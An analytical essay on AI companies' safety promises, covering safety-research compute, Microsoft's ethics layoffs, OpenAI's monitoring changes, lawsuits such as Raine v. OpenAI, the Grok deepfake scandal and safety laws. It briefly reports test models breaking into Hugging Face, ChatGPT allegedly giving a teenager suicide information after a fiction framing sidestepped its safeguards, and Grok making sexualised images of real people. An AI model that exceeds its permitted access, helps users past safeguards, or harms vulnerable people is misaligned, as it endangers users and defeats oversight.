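In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) cites a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that companies guarantee minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. Gan also asks where additional compute for safety should come from. A company can take it from customers, who then get slower or more limited service, or from research that makes models more capable, which delays new abilities and gives safety researchers more time to prepare for them.

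Gan compares these options in a mathematical model of a company whose regulator limits how much customers can lose. If the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed, taking compute from customers and using it for safety early on cuts it to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, the same policy cuts it to 14%. In both cases, also taking compute from capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point under the best rule tested. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions about how well safety research works, so they are not forecasts.

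Among the rules Gan tested that give safety a constant share of compute, committing to the share before knowing how well the research will work made outcomes only slightly worse, unless the safety work also made models more capable. If the model is roughly right, a company's uncertainty about how much compute its safety researchers will be able to use well years from now is not a good enough reason to avoid promising a specific share.

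In October 2026, Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that the company had already committed $200 million to studying the effects of AI, including on jobs, and thought that "bolder approaches may be needed".

Shareholders still had to approve the pledge when Anthropic announced it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Pledges 5% Equity to New Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reports that the fund could get another 2% of the shares each time Anthropic's valuation rises by 50% above a set baseline, if the board agrees. The pledge states an amount and a formula for increasing it, but leaves the purpose open. The fund is part of Anthropic and might give money to charities or directly to particular groups of people, but none of the money has to pay for research on preventing harm.

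### Microsoft's ethics and society team

A company can also cut the staff who do this work while still promising it. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* describes the end of Microsoft's ethics and society team, which had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers at its largest in 2020. In October 2022, Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. On 6 March 2023, it told the remaining members that it was eliminating the team as part of 10,000 job cuts.

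Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's rules, but a former employee said that people would read its principles and say "I don't know how this applies". The ethics team showed product designers how to apply the principles. It also made a role-playing game in which designers imagined how a product might hurt someone.

Microsoft said that its overall investment in responsible AI was growing. The Office of Responsible AI remained, and over six years the company had increased the number of people there and in its product teams accountable for putting the principles into practice. Meyer (2023) was unimpressed, and suggested in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* that Microsoft must have wondered whether it was possible to focus too much on AI ethics.

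Moving ethics staff into product teams can let them influence a design before it is finished, but it also puts them under managers whose job is to release the product. In a recording of the October meeting, John Montgomery, the vice president in charge, told the team that pressure from Microsoft's top executives to get OpenAI's models to customers was "very very high", and gave this as the reason for moving people. This supports the employees' view that Microsoft cared more about speed than about organising ethics work better.

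Platformer compared the case with Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru, but Microsoft's staff had no similar public fight over a research paper. Companies may more often lose this kind of research through reorganisations like Microsoft's, which attract less attention.

Four months after the layoffs, Microsoft endorsed all the White House commitments, including the one on empowering trust and safety teams, in *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023). That commitment names no team or number of staff, so Microsoft could comply without restoring the ethics team. Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft three of the four points on societal risks, but not the one for empowering trust and safety teams.

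### From a finding to a change

Research prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. Microsoft's ethics team tested Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, before its launch in 2022. The team found that a prompt with just an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images almost impossible to distinguish from the artist's own work. It warned in a memo that this could hurt artists and Microsoft's reputation, and proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for their work.

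Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in several test countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the memo's concerns. Both statements could be true if Microsoft made a smaller change.

OpenAI has been more open about some of what it learned from GPT-3. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) explains that people often misused its models in different ways from those the company had feared most. OpenAI also found gaps in existing tests of language models, so it was developing new tests and classifiers to fill them. A company that watches only for the misuse it expects will miss other kinds, and it cannot tell whether a new safeguard works if its tests do not measure the right thing.

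OpenAI added that basic safety research had significant commercial benefits. Companies therefore have good reasons to do some of this research even if they promise nothing. Promises matter more for research that might delay a product or make it less attractive, such as a study showing that lonely users become dependent on a chatbot. When OpenAI shelved its plan for erotic chats in 2026, it said it wanted to study emotional attachment first. If it revives the plan, it should publish that study so outsiders can see whether the results support the decision.

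Companies have also changed their rules in response to findings about misuse. After Anthropic saw customers running networks of fake accounts, for example, it gathered its scattered bans on deceptive campaigns into one section. Anthropic gave up little by making this change, because it already prohibited most of this activity and had little wish to keep these customers.

OpenAI made a more expensive change in August 2026. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) traces it to two events. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Then, on 7 August, a different, unreleased model called Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework.

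OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems and attacked them to find weaknesses. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and used smaller runs to test its safeguards. Its new monitoring system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, which OpenAI said it would not pass on to customers. This 20% is unrelated to the 2023 promise because it funds monitoring, not research on controlling superintelligence.

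The account comes from OpenAI, but the timing supports it, because the company announced the changes eleven days after the Astra results. Its safety framework probably helped. OpenAI had defined a "critical" level of risk before it knew how Astra would perform, so its leaders did not first have to argue about whether the results were serious. Microsoft's ethics team had no such threshold to cite when it warned about Bing Image Creator. For other harms, a company that promises research could also state in advance which results would make it change or delay a product.

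## How courts and regulators can hold companies to their promises

Most promises AI companies make about harm carry no penalty of their own, but breaking one may still break the law. Consumer protection law forbids companies from misleading their customers. Injured people can sue for damages, and regulators can act when a company's product produces something illegal. California, New York and the European Union have also turned some safety promises into legal duties. Governments and victims have opened many cases against the large AI developers since 2025, but few have reached a final decision.

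### When a broken promise is deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under a 1983 policy statement, the FTC considers a company's claim or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

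The agency has used this law for decades against websites that broke their privacy policies. The same reasoning could apply to an AI company. Suppose the company advertises that trained staff review every threat of violence, and parents choose its chatbot for that reason. If nobody reviews the threats, the advertisement is probably deceptive, even though no law required the company to promise a review.

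Many promises about AI are too vague to enforce. American courts excuse general boasts, which lawyers call puffery, and a promise to develop AI "responsibly" may be one. A promise also isn't deceptive just because the company later breaks it. The FTC would normally need to show that the company never meant to keep the promise, had no reasonable basis for it, or went on repeating it while no longer keeping it.

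The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order against the company and can seek penalties if the company violates the order. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the agency's claim that it had broken an earlier privacy order.

The FTC's cases about AI have mostly involved small firms. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming without evidence that its service performed like a real lawyer. In September 2025 the agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they protect children who use their chatbots as companions, but the orders were for a study, and the agency did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

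States have similar laws, which their attorneys general can enforce and which often let consumers sue too. Some allow fines for a first offence. California's maximum is $2,500 per violation, so the total can be large if a company makes the same false claim to millions of people. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records. Texas had a case because the firm had advertised a figure that could be checked, fewer than one severe error per 100,000 summaries, which the state alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain how it calculated such figures.

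### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Eight states, including Arizona, Iowa and West Virginia, sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, about harmful products, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They allege that the products encouraged violence and suicide and gave dangerous medical advice, among other harms. Iowa also objects to how OpenAI tested autonomous agents.

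The states accuse OpenAI of putting up a façade of safety. Among other evidence, they cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app, its largely abandoned non-profit status, and its pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, which they say it did not keep.

The age ratings are probably a better example of deception than the pledge on computing power. Parents look at the ratings when deciding whether a child may use an app, so a misleading one can plausibly change their decision. Few people will have chosen ChatGPT because of the pledge, and OpenAI can argue that it still has time to keep its promise. But the states can cite the pledge as part of a pattern in which OpenAI reassured the public and then did less than it had said.

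The eight states share lawyers, and their complaints share long passages, but each state sued separately in its own courts. Florida had brought a similar case in June, so nine state courts may consider many of the same claims and rule differently. One loss could be expensive for OpenAI even if it wins the other eight cases.

These suits followed months of pressure. In June, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that a group of states had asked OpenAI for information on a wide range of topics. OpenAI said it was cooperating. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, 15 states demanded more transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

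Many of the claims resemble earlier state claims against Meta over its social media services. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) announced the proposed settlement in August. Besides paying, Meta would have to change Instagram and Facebook substantially, and a court still has to approve the deal. The settlement suggests that state lawsuits can change how a very large company behaves. But it came almost three years after California and other states sued, and an AI company can release several generations of models in that time.

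Users can also invoke consumer law to challenge how a company enforces its rules. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action by two ChatGPT users, who allege that people at outside firms read millions of conversations and that OpenAI misled them about privacy. A company that promises both privacy and careful monitoring needs to tell users plainly who may read what they write.

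### Raine v. OpenAI

Injured people or their families can sue without proving that they relied on a promise. They have to show that the company was careless or its product was defective, and that this was a substantial cause of the harm.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August in state court in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide methods. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that the company did not end the conversations or alert anyone.

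In October 2025 his parents also alleged that OpenAI had once told its models to refuse to discuss self-harm, but in 2024 told them to stay in the conversation. OpenAI could defend this change because a chatbot that abruptly stops talking to a suicidal teenager may leave him feeling more alone. But if the new instructions kept him talking to ChatGPT when he needed a person, his parents have a strong argument that the model's design was defective.

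In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and argued that he had misused ChatGPT. Its terms required anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission and banned both using the service for self-harm and bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

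The last point could help OpenAI most, because his parents have to prove that ChatGPT contributed substantially to his death. The point about safeguards is weaker if he got around them as the complaint alleges, after ChatGPT itself told him it could provide the information if he wanted it for a story.

### Does an acceptable-use policy protect the company?

OpenAI's terms are a contract, and Adam's parents did not accept it. Minors in California can usually cancel their contracts, so the terms may not have bound Adam either.

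The argument about misuse does not depend on a contract. A manufacturer is generally not liable when somebody uses its product in a way it could not reasonably have foreseen. But OpenAI can hardly call self-harm unforeseeable when its own policy names it. Its self-harm classifiers are further evidence that the company expected some users to raise the subject.

OpenAI can reasonably reply that courts do not treat every warning about foreseeable misuse as an admission of guilt. Chainsaw manuals, for example, warn against cutting above shoulder height because the manufacturer foresees that people will try it. If a ban always counted against the company that wrote it, lawyers would advise companies to ban fewer uses.

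The better test is whether the rule was a sensible way to prevent the harm. It may be sensible for an adult who knows the rule and deliberately works around the safeguards to commit a crime. It is a poor way to protect a suicidal teenager, who is unlikely to look up the usage policy and may be in no state to follow it. A chainsaw manufacturer also can't watch its customers, but OpenAI's software was allegedly flagging Adam's messages as he sent them. The policy would be a much better defence if OpenAI had enforced it, for instance by having a trained person read the conversations after the first few dozen flags.

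Raine was one of the first of many such cases. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reported seven more that November, in which plaintiffs accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was manipulative. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced further suits in October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Bernard and Hendrix report that California's courts have combined many of the group's cases into one coordinated proceeding.

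Section 230, a US law from 1996, generally protects social media companies and other websites from liability for what their users post. According to TNW (2026), courts have rejected this defence for chatbots. This makes sense, because a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own product.

Injury cases can still end without a ruling on who is responsible. In January 2026 the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several suits over harm to teenagers, so no jury decided them. Settlements may get families money sooner, but other companies do not learn what the law requires of them. Injury law also does little about small harms to many people, such as those from misleading political messages, since no single victim has lost enough to sue.

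### The sexualised images made with Grok

OpenAI says that Adam Raine broke its rules by getting around its safeguards. Users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, broke xAI's rules with much less effort. Those rules prohibited "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and the sexualisation or exploitation of children. But in late 2025 and early 2026, people on Musk's social platform X could give Grok a photograph of a real woman or child and simply ask it to undress the person.

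*States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which Virginia alleges that Grok's image tools reached all users in December 2025, and that the company removed standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" designed to produce nudity. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She also writes that Grok made at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that number from a sample, so "at least" is too confident, but the true figure was probably very large.

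X first put the responsibility on users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes X's warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as people who upload it. In November, SpaceXSI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX) blamed "bad actors". It said that it had promptly tightened its protections, and that it acts against accounts and notifies the police.

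Those users behaved badly, and many may have committed crimes, but xAI could have stopped Grok from making the images. Its written ban protected nobody while Grok kept making what the ban prohibited. Punishing users also comes too late for a girl whose picture thousands of people have already seen.

The company restricted Grok in January 2026. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images, even when users said the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

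### What regulators did about Grok

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep people from seeing it, and remove it quickly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) gives the maximum fine as £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to block the site in Britain.

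Three weeks later Ofcom concluded that it could investigate X, which distributed the images, but not xAI, which built the tool that made them. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026) explains that the Act limits Ofcom's power over images made by standalone chatbots. The case is therefore about whether X dealt with the risk of the images spreading on its platform, and Ofcom can punish only X in this case.

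Ofcom narrowed the case in October. It had found that some users could see pornography on X without proving their age, a problem not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed this immediately, and Ofcom paused its examination of X's duties to children to concentrate on illegal content. The investigation had led to one improvement without a fine, but nine months after it began, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding on the images that prompted it.

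The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The law requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services, and to send the Commission a special report before adding a feature with a critical effect on those risks (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

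Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, although it was built into the platform. One report called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have covered it. If the Commission agrees, it should find it easier to prove that the assessments are missing than that X's safeguards were too weak, since it already has the reports.

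By early December the Commission had not reached a decision. Its only earlier fine under the Act, €120 million against X, partly for misleading blue checkmarks, followed a two-year investigation. At that pace, a decision on Grok would come in 2028. The Commission also faces political resistance. In September the US Justice Department backed X's attempt to have the fine annulled (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

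California acted faster but with a weaker tool, a cease-and-desist letter. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in mid-January and within days demanded that xAI stop creating and distributing the images (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). The letter cited a state law on deepfake pornography, which The Mendocino Voice's *California orders Elon Musk’s AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026) reported had been in force for only two weeks. A company that ignores such a letter pays nothing unless the state goes to court. In February, Bonta was still trying to confirm that the conduct had stopped, and he said that xAI had deflected responsibility and still let paying subscribers make some sexualised content (The Standard, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*).

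Virginia and Oregon went to court on 23 November, arguing under their consumer protection laws that Musk's companies harmed consumers by leaving out safeguards.

The EU has passed a more direct rule. Since 2 December, its AI Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that the ban covers systems sold for this purpose and systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. A company that sells a general image tool therefore has to build in safeguards and can't rely on its usage policy.

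Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs new rules when it has not enforced the old ones. She is right that slow enforcement is the main problem, but the ban also covers small "nudification" apps that the rules for very large platforms do not reach. Those apps may be the hardest to catch. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. These gaps should matter less for Grok on X, because the Commission's AI Office handles AI systems built into very large platforms.

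### Laws on published safety policies

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act address companies' promises directly. The two state laws focus on catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It places its strictest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

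| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (European Union) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policies | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Largely follows California | Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks, but need not publish a full policy |
| Truthful statements | Bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the policy | Also penalises false statements | Penalises incorrect or misleading information given to the regulator |
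| Acceptable-use policies | Developers must publish general restrictions on use with each new frontier model | Largely follows California | Most developers must give them to firms that build on the model and, on request, to the regulator |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
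| In force in December 2026? | Yes, since January 2026 | No, starts in January 2027 | Yes, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

SB 53 does more than the other two laws to make a safety policy binding. A large developer that writes a test or safeguard into its policy under SB 53 and then skips it can be fined. California does not have to show that any customer relied on the policy, though it might have to in a deception case. However, only the attorney general can seek the fine, and the ban on misleading statements exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

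A company can also defend itself by reading its own policy narrowly. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. OpenAI had released a coding model that it rated a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said the release lacked safeguards that OpenAI's policy required for such a model. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. A company can benefit from unclear wording in its own policy unless courts read ambiguous promises against the company that made them.

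The results in the Raine and Grok cases were terrible, but none of the conduct would obviously fall under SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The law's penalties are also small for the largest developers. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, a $1 million fine would be 0.01% of revenue, while the European maximum of 3% would cost it $300 million.

The European law covers more developers and more kinds of risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists large-scale risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also describes a tool for employees to report violations in confidence and a separate channel for firms that build on another company's model. Both could be valuable. A tutoring company that buys access to a model, for instance, may be the first to notice that the developer's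 documents are wrong. But developers have until August 2027 to comply for models on the market before August 2025.

In the United States, Congress had several bills on frontier AI before it in December 2026, but none was law.

### Does liability lead companies to promise less?

If courts punish broken promises, a cautious lawyer may advise a company to promise less about safety research, or to write "may" where it would once have written "will", since a company can't break a promise it never made. Eight states are now using OpenAI's pledge of computing power against it, which supports that advice.

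Privacy law offers a comparison, because American regulators have treated privacy policies as enforceable promises since the 1990s. *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos et al., 2021) studied about a million of these policies and found that their median length had doubled in twenty years and that they had become harder to read. Lawyers trying to avoid liability may well have contributed, but the study does not show how much, because new laws also required companies to disclose more and websites came to collect far more data.

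The evidence from AI companies is mixed. Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy on severe risks separate from its SB 53 framework, so it can be ambitious in the policy and careful in the framework, which the state can enforce. But the separation also has innocent reasons, since the voluntary policy covers plans and recommendations that do not suit a legal document.

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic also changed its voluntary policy, dropping a pledge not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards. The timing fits the objection, but Anthropic gave other reasons, telling Time that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors raced ahead. Liability had even less to do with Google's removal of its weapons pledge in 2025, since nobody had sued the company for breaking it.

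OpenAI has made more promises as it has faced more lawsuits. After the families from Tumbler Ridge sued, it published its policy on reporting users to the police and promised regular safety reports. A month after the eight states sued, it agreed to let in four outside assessors. A company being sued needs to reassure customers and regulators, which it can't do by staying silent. Liability may have affected the wording of OpenAI's promises more than their number. For example, its planned safety reports are to include "relevant data", but it hasn't specified which data.

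The loss would also be smaller if liability mainly discouraged promises that companies did not intend to keep. Such promises can do harm, because a parent who believes a chatbot is safe for children may supervise a child less. The greater danger is that companies would give up honest but uncertain goals, such as solving a hard research problem within four years. Courts can protect such goals by punishing companies for misdescribing what they have done, but not for research that fails.

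Legislators can also stop companies from avoiding liability by making no promises. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety policy. But the law lets developers decide most of what the policy says, so they can still comply by promising little. A stricter law could require each company to state how much computing power it uses for safety research and how many people review dangerous conversations. The company would still choose the numbers, but customers could compare them with competitors' numbers, and a regulator could check whether they were true.
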